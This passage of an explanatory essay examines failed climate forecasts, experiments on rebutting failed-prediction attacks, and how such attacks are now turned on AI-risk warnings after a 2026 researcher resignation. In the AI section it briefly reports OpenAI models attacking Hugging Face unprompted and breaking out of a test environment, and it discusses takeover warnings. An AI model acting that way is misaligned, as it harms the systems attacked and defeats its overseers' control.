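A day later, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates", and its leaders said they regretted the "poor application" of its procedures. They did not say that the date was wrong or give a better one, and they called the panel's broader conclusion about glacier loss "robust". In February people could still download the chapter without any sign of a correction. Bagla reports that the panel first called the claim "erroneous" in its 2014 report. That report projected that the glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68% with 3.7°C.

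The broader conclusion was sound, and one bad paragraph in a 938-page volume does not discredit the rest. But the IPCC's leaders handled the error badly. Their own reviewers had given them the right answer before publication, and saying plainly that the date was wrong would have done them very little harm.

### What the InterAcademy Council changed

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council had a $950,000 contract for the review, with further money from several governments, and published its report on 30 August.

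The council's committee judged the assessment process successful overall. It blamed the glacier error on authors who did not consider comments carefully and on the review editors, who should have made sure they did. Reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on the drafts of the whole 2007 assessment, and this volume was part of the problem. The committee also criticised the IPCC's response to the error as slow and inadequate. The IPCC's leaders explained that its main communications post had been vacant at the time.

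The committee found a wider problem in how the authors had expressed certainty. Each of the IPCC's three working groups relied mainly on a different scale.

| Scale | What it rates | Example | Main user in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The chance of a defined outcome | "Very likely" means more than 90% | Physical science group |
| Confidence | The chance that a finding is correct | "High confidence" means about 8 in 10 | Impacts group |
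| Level of understanding | The amount of evidence and of agreement | "High agreement, medium evidence" | Emission cuts group |

(The glacier paragraph's "very high" likelihood was not a term on any of these scales, though some newspapers read it as one.)

The impacts group had assigned "high confidence" to claims with little evidence and to claims too vague to be wrong. One of these claims was that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The committee noted that "up to" arguably makes such a statement certain to be true. The UN's warning of "up to" 50 million environmental refugees had the same flaw.

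Vague claims make an assessment harder to attack for failed predictions, but they give governments very little information. The committee wanted authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and to explain how they had arrived at them. It also wanted them to print the numbers beside words such as "likely", which people interpret differently. These changes would make the IPCC's statements more useful and easier to prove wrong.

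The IPCC accepted most of the advice. It wrote new guidance on uncertainty for its authors, set up an executive committee, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a communications strategy. It limited future chairs to one term but refused to have an elected executive director. Pachauri welcomed the review but declined to resign, according to *IPCC in for change of climate* in Down To Earth, the magazine that had first printed the wrong year. The IPCC (2012) announced in June that the reforms were complete.

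The IPCC also adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors in May 2011. The procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time (IPCC, 2024). The glacier date would qualify. The 2007 projections of sea ice loss, which proved far too slow, presumably would not, because the authors were reporting results from the best models available. This distinction is sensible, and critics who treat every missed projection as a blunder ignore it.

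### Rebuttals and fact-checks

Volunteers at the rebuttal site Skeptical Science responded to the glacier admission within a day. Cook (2010), in *The IPCC's 2035 prediction about Himalayan glaciers*, called the error "unfortunate" and wrote that most of the glaciers were still "disappearing at an accelerating rate". His figures were less dramatic. More than 80% of the glaciers in western China had retreated, but they had lost only 4.5% of their combined area in 50 years. Skeptical Science later conceded that the IPCC did not respond to the error quickly.

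Science Feedback, a non-profit group that asks scientists to rate press articles, has criticised exaggeration on both sides. Four days after *The Observer* published its interview with Wadhams, the group published its *Analysis of "Next year or the year after"* (2016). The reviewers scored the interview −0.6 for credibility, and most of them labelled it alarmist. Wadhams had said that losing the ice could add 50% to the impact of global warming. Kyle Armour of the University of Washington put the contribution of sea-ice loss at about 10%, even with the Antarctic included. Several reviewers feared that such failed predictions would make people distrust climate scientists in general.

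Science Feedback's reviewers were even harsher on the 2019 *New York Times* op-ed that accused scientists of having badly underestimated climate change, scoring it −0.8. Its author, Eugene Linden, wrote that the IPCC's 1990 report had expected change at a "stately pace". The reviewers pointed out that the report had projected slightly faster warming than later occurred. One of them, Amber Kerr, thought raising public concern was a worthy goal but that criticising scientists for timidity was the wrong way to pursue it. These reviews show scientists correcting writers who shared their concern about warming, though a few reviews can't prove that the group is even-handed.

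### What the responses cost and who heard them

| Response | How fast it came | Cost | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClimate post on extrapolation | More than four years after Gore's speech | The authors' time | Readers of a specialist blog |
| Criticism of Wadhams's 2016 interview | Within four days | Scientists' time | Blog and fact-check readers, then some *Telegraph* readers |
| Sea Ice Outlook | Every year | Mainly the forecasters' time | Mostly specialists |
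| IPCC's statement of regret | Nearly three years after publication, and under ten weeks after Bagla's report | Little money but some reputation | Newspaper readers worldwide |
| InterAcademy Council review | About seven months after the statement | At least $950,000 | Governments and scientists |
| Skeptical Science post on the glaciers | One day after the statement | Volunteers' time | Readers of the site |

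Estimates of the audiences are partly guesswork, because nobody seems to have measured how many people heard both an original claim and its correction. A reader of Hawkins's blog remembered a campaign meeting in 2012 where Wadhams predicted that the ice would be gone within a few years, and a frightened young man rushed out, saying he couldn't cope. The reader was glad of Hawkins's post but wondered how it could reach the many thousands of people who had heard Wadhams in the media.

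The IPCC's statement probably spread the furthest, because an admission by a Nobel-winning panel is more newsworthy than a disagreement on a blog. Much of the coverage was hostile, such as Fox News' *U.N. Panel's Glacier-Disaster Claims Melting Away*. In 2025 a reader of Schmidt's article still complained that "we will never hear the end of it".

Critics also kept using the Arctic dates. After the ice minimum of September 2016, Bastasch, in *The Arctic Was Supposed To Be Ice-Free In 2016*, quoted Wadhams's forecast as the prediction of "some 'experts'", although Hawkins and others had rejected such forecasts only weeks earlier. Stephen Moore was still using Gore's version in 2026. The scientists' objections are a good answer to the claim that the whole field shared the forecast, but the quotations are still real.

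## Which responses have been shown to work?

A reply to a failed-prediction attack can work in four ways. It can correct a belief, preserve trust in scientists, last for weeks, or change which policies people support. A reply that does one of these often fails to do the others. In an experiment reported in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read either a newspaper article about climate change or a control article. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations. A combined measure of beliefs, policy support, actions and donations rose by only 0.07. (A rise of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, would lift a person from the middle of a group to just above 58% of it.)

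Most experiments on replies to arguments against climate science measure beliefs within minutes of the reply. Nearly all of them also test replies to false claims, such as a petition that misrepresents how many experts doubt global warming. The forecast of an ice-free Arctic by 2013 is harder to answer because a scientist did make it and it failed. Replies that work against false claims may not work when critics cite a real failure like this one.

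### Stating the uncertainty

Forecasters can prepare for a possible miss by saying how unsure they are. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults (Stanford News, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, 2019). Some participants read only that scientists expected the sea to rise by about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third group read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

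*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019) reports that the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both ends of the range than among those who read the single figure. The worst case alone did not have this effect.

Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This lowered the share with high trust to 4.9 points below the level for the single figure. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe advises scientists to weigh the pros and cons of disclosing different kinds of uncertainty. That advice is awkward when the unpredictable part is real and important, because a scientist who leaves it out may gain trust at first but lose it when something unexpected happens.

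Wieslaw Maslowski's Arctic forecast resembled the version in Howe's trial that did not help, because the public heard an early date without a late one. But Howe's participants answered long before anyone could check the forecast they were given, so the trial can't show whether a range protects forecasters after a miss. A range as wide as "1 to 7 feet" also makes a miss less likely because it covers so many outcomes.

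### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument and showing them its flaw before they meet it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans recruited online. The misleading argument was a real petition's claim that more than 31,000 American scientists reject the case for dangerous warming.

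Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, before and after reading the material. Some first saw a pie chart that put the figure at 97%. A short inoculation warned them that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided. A longer one added that fewer than 1% of the petition's signatories had a background in climate science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

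| What participants read | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about climate (a word puzzle) | +0.4 |
| Pie chart | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Pie chart, then petition | About 0 |
| Pie chart, short inoculation, then petition | +6.5 |
| Pie chart, long inoculation, then petition | +12.7 |

The petition erased the gain from the pie chart, but the two inoculations preserved about one-third and two-thirds of it. Republicans' estimates fell by 8 points when the petition directly followed the pie chart, but rose by 7 when the short inoculation came between them.

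Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a more general warning in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. They told some participants about a cigarette advertisement that had cited 20,679 physicians, as an example of using unqualified people to fake expert support. The warning did not mention the petition that some of them would read next. Among the 392 Americans in this experiment, the petition mainly affected strong supporters of free markets, who became less convinced that humans are warming the planet unless they had read the warning first.

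In another experiment by the same team, with 714 people, a news article that gave contrarians and mainstream scientists equal space lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 69% to 64%. An inoculation, in the form of a warning about such articles, kept the estimate at 70%. The warning also lowered trust in the contrarians, but it did not raise trust in climate scientists or support for climate policy.

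A larger test in 12 countries was much less encouraging. The researchers gave 6,816 people one of six short inoculations, or none, and then showed most of them 20 real tweets that attacked climate science or climate policy. The tweets made people feel 0.33 standard deviations less positive about climate action. None of the inoculations clearly reduced this effect, and the researchers could rule out any protection as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Only a message asking people to think about accuracy helped, making them slightly better at telling true climate statements from false ones.

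Differences between the tests help reconcile their results. In the experiments on Americans, nobody read more than one misleading text, and the most successful inoculation refuted the exact petition that participants were about to read. The texts in the 12-country test were broader and were tested against 20 claims. An exploratory analysis suggested that five of the six texts protected people against the first tweet. Critics usually present failed predictions in long lists, like the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of 29, so the 12-country test, with its discouraging results, is probably closer to what an inoculated reader would face.

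### Answering on the spot

Scientists more often have to counter an attack after it happens than before. Six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States tested replies to someone who had just argued against the science. Five were about vaccination, and one, with 148 Germans, was about climate change. An advocate for the science either corrected the facts or exposed the speaker's technique, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe, which no medical product can be.

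Across the experiments, correcting the facts reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and exposing the technique reduced it by 0.31. Doing both was no more effective than doing one. In the climate experiment, exposing the technique helped (0.40) but correcting the facts made no detectable difference (−0.04). That experiment had so few participants that the margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that exposing the technique works better than correcting the facts.

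The audience's opinion of the recommended behaviour fell most when nobody replied to the critic, but it usually fell during the debate even when someone did. An advocate who answers a critic in public should therefore expect to limit the harm, not to win the audience over.

Skeptical Science has tested its written rebuttals on visitors to its site. For *Our new research is published* (2026), its volunteers invited people who had reached one of the site's 250 or more rebuttals through Google to rate a climate fact or myth before and after reading the rebuttal. Belief in the myths fell, most among people whose initial views were least accurate.

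The test is realistic but weak. Only 6,261 of the 858,016 people who saw the invitation finished (0.7%), and they were probably more open-minded than the rest. The test also had no comparison group, so regression toward the mean, as in the Arctic ice after 2012, could explain part of the largest shifts.

Efforts to correct false beliefs can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in three countries. In the United States and Poland, these reduced belief in both false and true claims. Teaching people to distrust the forecasts that critics quote could similarly make them distrust all forecasts.

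Repeating a claim to refute it risks making it more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which even people who accept climate science rated sceptical claims as truer when they had seen them before. Repetition had a similar effect on sceptical and scientific claims, so a reply should repeat its own main point at least as often as the critic's.

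### Saying that scientists agree

The message that 97% of climate scientists agree is among the most heavily tested in climate communication. It reliably changes what people think scientists believe, as the pie chart did. Its other effects are less certain. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found a short-run effect on beliefs about climate change, but none on support for policy or donations of real money. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* reanalysed an earlier study by van der Linden and others and found no significant difference between people who had read the message and those who hadn't, in either their beliefs about climate change or their support for public action.

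Misleading claims also seem to change support for action less than they change beliefs. In the first experiment of *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people who saw misinformation after a consensus message estimated scientific agreement at 83%, compared with 90% for those who did not. Their support for action was not significantly lower.

Citing scientific consensus is a particularly weak answer to a failed prediction, because the critic is arguing that the experts get things wrong. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans how much they would believe in human-caused warming at different levels of scientific agreement. Belief rose on average as agreement rose, partly because people inferred that the scientists were skilled. Inferences about the scientists accounted for 9% to 45% of the effect, depending on the sample. But when agreement rose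 from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced. A listener who has just heard about several missed forecasts may infer that the scientists share a bias, rather than that they are skilled.

### How long do the effects last?

*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports a four-round survey experiment in which Americans read randomly assigned articles about climate change. The last round had 2,898 participants. Science coverage made beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans and people who denied that humans were causing climate change. Both gains faded over the following rounds.

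Opinion pieces by sceptics also weakened the gains. Porter says in IDDP's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* that the benefits of science coverage were "all but eliminated" after people read them. Articles about the two parties fighting over climate policy did not have this effect. A scientist who corrects a newspaper column on failed predictions should therefore expect the next sceptical column to undo much of the correction's effect.

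Inoculation fades as well. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* cites earlier work that found no significant decay after one week, while other researchers have detected some after two. Its first study exposed people to the misleading petition immediately after inoculation, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. As the title indicates, reminders that refresh people's memory of the inoculation make it last longer. Such reminders are practical in a school course but much less so for the general public.

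Conversations with AI models have had mixed results. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues had 1,947 people describe their main reservation about climate change. Some then discussed it with an AI model instructed to address it. The conversation significantly weakened their reservations, while a standard consensus message did not. It also made people more willing to make sacrifices. About 35 to 40% of the effect remained after a month.

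Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland found that conversations with ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on sceptics, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* that these effects had disappeared after two weeks. They also note that Czarnek's team measured specific reservations, while Hornsey's measured general scepticism. Specific doubts may be easier to change than a general outlook, which could explain why Hornsey's team found smaller effects.

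Remshard and colleagues ran a trial with 1,201 Americans who were already worried about the climate. A chatbot with added climate knowledge helped them rank personal actions by how much they cut emissions, but not significantly more than a web search did. The chatbot did not change their support for climate policy, which was already so strong that it had little room to rise.

AI models have done better against conspiracy theories. ZME Science's *AI chatbots turn conspiracy theorists into skeptics through dialogue* reports that a conversation cut belief in people's chosen theory by about 21%, compared with 1% in a control group, and the effect had hardly faded two months later. The difference may arise because a conspiracy theory makes a factual claim that evidence can contradict, whereas many of the reservations Czarnek's participants described were about feeling overwhelmed or about the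 cost of climate policy. Failed predictions were not among the three most common reservations.

### Admitting the miss and showing the record

Scientists who discuss failed forecasts often recommend admitting the error and pointing to the field's wider record, but there is little evidence on whether either works. Orchinik and colleagues came close to testing the second by having some of their 2,545 participants read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. The paragraph raised belief in human-caused warming by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale and the perceived skill of mainstream climate scientists by about 2.1, but it hardly changed how biased people thought the scientists were. It didn't cover how accurate the field's forecasts had been, so a real track record might do better or worse.

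The American trial of 20 messages about climate scientists, which also includes an article on how well old models predicted warming, tests a message that admits a modelling error. In that message, reproduced in the trial's *Questionnaire*, the climate scientist Douglas Maraun says that models underestimated how fast European summers were warming, because they did not handle changes in air pollution correctly, and that later research improved them.

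Even if this message raises trust, that won't tell us much about how to respond to the ice forecast. Maraun admits that models projected too little warming, an error that doesn't help critics of alarmism. He also praises teamwork between scientists in the same text, so a gain in trust could come from that. In a better test, a scientist would admit that a colleague's famous warning was exaggerated. In one of the experiments on psychology's failed findings, people trusted the field less after reading about its planned reforms, which is some reason for caution.

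### Three replies to one attack

Suppose someone says, "They said the ice would be gone by 2013." A reply could give only the relevant fact:

> Arctic sea ice is shrinking. At its September low, it typically covers about a third less ocean than it did in the early 1980s.

This response is short and accurate, and it doesn't repeat the failed forecast. Nyhan and colleagues' results suggest that such facts can temporarily improve beliefs across party lines. But facts alone did not detectably help attitudes in the climate debate experiment. The response also doesn't address the forecast the critic asked about, and listeners may notice.

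A second reply exposes only the technique:

> You are judging a whole field by one forecast. Anyone can make forecasters look foolish by quoting only their misses. How accurate were the field's other forecasts?

The debate experiments give slightly more support to this version, and Cook and colleagues found that explaining a general trick can protect people who encounter it later. In both cases, however, the claim being rebutted was misleading from the start, whereas here the critic can correctly reply that Al Gore and John Kerry repeated the forecast to very large audiences. The response also works only if its last question has a good answer, and there is one for global temperature but not for every kind of climate forecast.

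The third version admits the miss and gives the fuller record:

> One researcher did say in 2007 that the Arctic summer ice could be gone by 2013, and Al Gore and John Kerry spread the warning. The prediction was wrong because he had extended a short trend too far. The IPCC's projections that year had the ice melting too slowly. The September ice has shrunk by about a third since the early 1980s, though it has hardly declined since 2007. The IPCC thinks a practically ice-free September is likely before 2050.

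Only this version answers the attack itself, and a critic can't embarrass the speaker by revealing something left out. But it has the least evidence of persuading anyone. The closest evidence is the small gain that Orchinik and colleagues found. The debate experiments found no benefit from combining two kinds of reply, so the extra length may achieve little. Howe's trial supports giving a best and a worst case, but the IPCC's "likely before 2050" is not a firm latest date, and presenting it as one would invite another failed-prediction attack.

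The full version is still best where there is room for it, because it is the most accurate and no trial shows that it does harm. Where there is room for only one sentence, a speaker could admit the error and show why it doesn't discredit the field by saying, "That forecast was wrong, but it came from one researcher, and the IPCC never made it."

| Response | What the tests found | How long it lasted | State of the evidence |
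|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a best and a worst case | High trust rose by 7.9 points in one US trial | Unknown | Tested and supported, for trust |
| Adding that some damage is unpredictable | High trust fell by 4.9 points in the same trial | Unknown | Tested, and it lowered trust |
| Inoculation against one misleading text | Protected beliefs about scientific agreement in three US experiments | At least a week | Tested and supported, for beliefs |
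| Inoculation against many claims | Little protection against 20 tweets in 12 countries | – | Tested with mixed results |
| Rebuttal straight after an attack | Reduced the damage in six experiments, five of them about vaccines | Unknown | Tested and supported, but little on climate |
| Science news coverage | More accurate beliefs and more support for government action | Faded between survey rounds | Tested and supported, but short-lived |
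| Consensus message | Changed beliefs about scientists, with little effect on policy support | Short-run effects | Tested with mixed results |
| Conversation with an AI model | Weakened specific doubts more than general scepticism | From under two weeks to over a month | Tested with mixed results |
| History of climate science | Belief rose by 2.4 points out of 100 in one US trial | Unknown | Tested and supported, but small |
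| Admitting a missed forecast | One message in a US trial admits an underestimate | – | In use, with little direct evidence |
| Showing hits and misses together | An article in the same trial covers the accuracy of old models | – | In use, with little direct evidence |
| Public bets and forecasting contests | They score forecasters, but their effect on public trust is unclear | – | In use, with little direct evidence |

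## Are AI warnings now attacked in the same way?

Critics of AI warnings reuse much of the argument against climate science, including its examples of Al Gore's prediction about ice and Paul Ehrlich's about famine. The dates in the best-known AI warnings have not passed yet, so these critics mostly cite failed predictions about the climate or population. This argument is sound only if the AI warnings share the methods of the failed predictions, or the poor judgement behind them. Other critics, including some who accept climate science, accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to promote themselves.

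### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

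He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He considered the companies' safety research inadequate given the pressure to compete, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

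Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

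Coxon's sentence describes what developers believe and gives no odds. Hubinger gave odds, but for the decade to 2036, so his figure doesn't support "by the end of the decade". It was also one person's estimate, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. So there is good evidence that many experts think AI could kill everyone, but much less evidence that they expect it within about four years.

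Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that growing hostility to data centres had made the audience more receptive. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether a warning is true.

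*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) traces the outcry to a series of security incidents. In the most notable, in July, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". This warning is much easier to attack than Coxon's, because the period it covers ends in September 2027. If no such swarm has appeared by then, critics can quote a missed AI date, and the "could" will probably be dropped, as it was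 from Wieslaw Maslowski's Arctic forecast.

### Trump calls AI fears a hoax

President Trump responded on 14 September in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He dismissed the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

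*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump compared these fears to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments. He later suggested that the people who wanted guardrails on AI had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. Gearino (2026) called this *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*.

This was guilt by association more than a failed-prediction attack, because none of the quoted posts named an AI forecast that had failed. Trump had come closer to the full argument in his May post about RCP8.5, quoted by the Associated Press (2026), because he pointed to a particular set of projections, though he was wrong about what they were and who had withdrawn them.

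His position on AI was also inconsistent. He called the danger a hoax but credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. In June the White House had used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline. This suggests that it considered some AI risks real, though possibly only ones much smaller than the end of humanity.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes how the posts built on a story that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley were already telling. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's post, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a "psyop", a coordinated psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and the threat freely available AI models posed to the big companies.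 Funding can explain why a warning spreads, but Sacks would still have to show that the warning is false. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also called the risks overblown. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, so anyone who rejects warnings because of the speaker's interests should also discount his reassurance.

ABC News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed a slower pace and said the industry would need the government's help with international coordination. Trump argued that restraint could let China overtake the United States. If he agreed on limits with China, that would be hard to reconcile with his claim that a strong president is enough of a guardrail. But if the limits concerned some other danger, such as the use of AI in weapons, he could still consistently deny that AI will take over the world.

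### How the climate examples were carried over

Writers were comparing AI warnings with climate warnings well before Coxon resigned. In December 2023, the British online magazine Spiked (2023) complained that mocking fears of a "Terminator AI" had become as bad for a career as questioning "existential" climate change.

*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights, 2026), an editorial published three days after Coxon's post, is the most direct example of the attack on climate warnings being extended to AI. It opens with quotations from Coxon, Greta Thunberg and Ehrlich. It misquotes Coxon as saying that "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", though it quotes him correctly a few lines later. Changing "could" to "can" matters little, but the misquotation also omits that Coxon was reporting what the developers believe, so he appears to state it as fact. The Thunberg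 quotation similarly omits the scientist whose warning she believed she was passing on.

The editorial also cites Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that "we could use up" the world's proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. It says in response that reserves in the United States have since grown by 28%. The world didn't run out of oil, but a figure for one country is an odd reply to a claim about the whole world.

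None of the three earlier forecasters worked on AI, so their mistakes aren't evidence about the methods of people who do. The editorial can fairly claim that forecasts of doom are common and usually wrong. That is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing the next one, but not to stop looking at the evidence. Rode and Fischbeck pointed out that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

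Hubinger's estimate also allows for a quiet decade, which would be only weak evidence against it. If his 10% figure is exactly right, there is still a 90% chance that 2036 will arrive safely and critics will add him to their lists. A reader who today gives equal weight to his estimate and to a theory with no danger should still give his estimate about 47% after a quiet decade (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

Some arguments against AI warnings on climate-contrarian sites don't depend on the comparison with climate predictions. In *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, published on Watts Up With That? the same day as the editorial, Worrall (2026) objects that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". He is right that there is a large gap between the attack on Hugging Face and human extinction. Gore's record can't settle whether AI could close that gap.

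### Two articles, step by step

A failed-prediction attack needs a dated prediction that failed, a speaker who represents the field, a reason to doubt the field's other warnings, and policy advice that depends on those warnings. Two articles published before Coxon resigned are detailed enough to check against these requirements.

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* opens by recalling predictions of ice-free Arctics, drowned coastal cities and hundreds of millions of climate refugees that "came with confident dates attached", but it gives no dates and names nobody who made them. Some of these predictions were made and failed, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to find out which.

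The article then names people and institutions that have warned about both dangers. Bill McKibben, who wrote the 1989 climate book *The End of Nature*, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned of ecological collapse and now warns of AI. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* considers both dangers when it sets its Doomsday Clock. But the article quotes no failed prediction by any of the three, so it gives no reason to distrust their judgement. They also don't represent AI research, the field in which Coxon, Hubinger and Marks work.

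The article's argument about jobs is better because it uses evidence about AI. It cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found "stability, not major disruption" in the American labour market, and research by Anthropic that found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. These findings are good evidence against the claim that AI has already put millions out of work. But the article is attacking a forecast, in a Senate committee report from Sanders's side, that AI and automation might eliminate almost 100 million American jobs within ten years. The findings don't refute that forecast, because most of the decade is still to come. Employment figures are also irrelevant to whether people could lose control of AI.

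The article rejects a proposal by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop building new data centres. Such a halt may be a bad idea, but some support for it doesn't depend on forecasts of doom. In a poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity rates.

The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) is more exact about the climate, saying that Gore predicted the Arctic's summer ice would be gone by 2014. The year 2014 was the earliest date in his Nobel and Copenhagen speeches, though he hedged it both times. The ice survived, so the column passes the second step and most of the first.

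The column targets Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer at Google X and the subject of a documentary called *Chasing Utopia*. It calls him "the Al Gore of AI" and mocks the film's billing as the *Inconvenient Truth* of the digital age. The billing invited the comparison, but Gore's error doesn't show that Gawdat is wrong. It is even less relevant to Geoffrey Hinton, who also appears in the film and won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. The column's remark that elites panicked about the printing press and television is similarly weak, because neither could act without a person operating it.

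The column makes one argument that does not depend on climate predictions. It says many people in the industry expect systems built on language models to become very good at particular tasks and nothing more. If they were right, that would be a strong reason to doubt the AI warnings.

The column argues against regulation with a prediction of its own. It says companies have every incentive to be careful, because if a rogue chatbot escaped from a laboratory, "it will destroy their businesses". Two months later OpenAI's models reportedly broke out of a test environment, but by September the company was preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. OpenAI did pause some training to investigate, so the incentive exists, but it was much weaker than the column predicted.

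### Have the prophets moved, and can anyone prove them wrong?

The two articles disagree about who is giving the warnings. The Dossier says that the same people have moved from climate to AI, while The Spectator Australia says that a "new cast of Jeremiahs" has replaced the climate campaigners. Both can be partly right, but only the first version lets critics cite failed climate predictions as the track record of the people now warning about AI. If those people are new, critics have to find the newcomers' own mistakes.

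Newport describes one such mistake in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This is only an anecdote about an unnamed person, but a confident AI forecast that failed is better evidence about AI forecasters than anything Ehrlich wrote.

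The Dossier also calls the warnings "unfalsifiable". If layoffs come, it says, the alarmists claim they were right, and if layoffs don't come, the alarmists say the danger was averted or delayed. This is hard to reconcile with its complaint about missed dates, since a prediction that has failed was falsifiable. The charge makes more sense against a movement than against a forecast, because each dated prediction can fail without the movement ever admitting it was wrong.

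Coxon's statement is open to this criticism, because even if AI hasn't killed everyone by 2030, it may still be true that it "could" have. Hubinger's 10% estimate is somewhat better, though one outcome can't show whether it was right. Amodei's warning is the easiest to check, since security researchers can test what swarms of AI agents can do.

The Dossier protects its view in much the same way. It admits that entry-level hiring has weakened in some fields, such as junior software jobs, but blames managers who believe the alarm. It can then treat a fall in hiring as evidence that the alarm is harmful and steady hiring as evidence that it is false. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether hiring fell most where managers were most worried or where AI was actually doing the work.

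### Is the warning an advertisement?

The most common criticism that doesn't depend on past failed predictions is that talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful and helps them shape the rules. Some climate contrarians make this criticism. In *UN Tries to Insert itself into Calls for AI Regulation*, Worrall (2026) describes an "AI drawbridge theory" that established companies want red tape because it keeps out new competitors.

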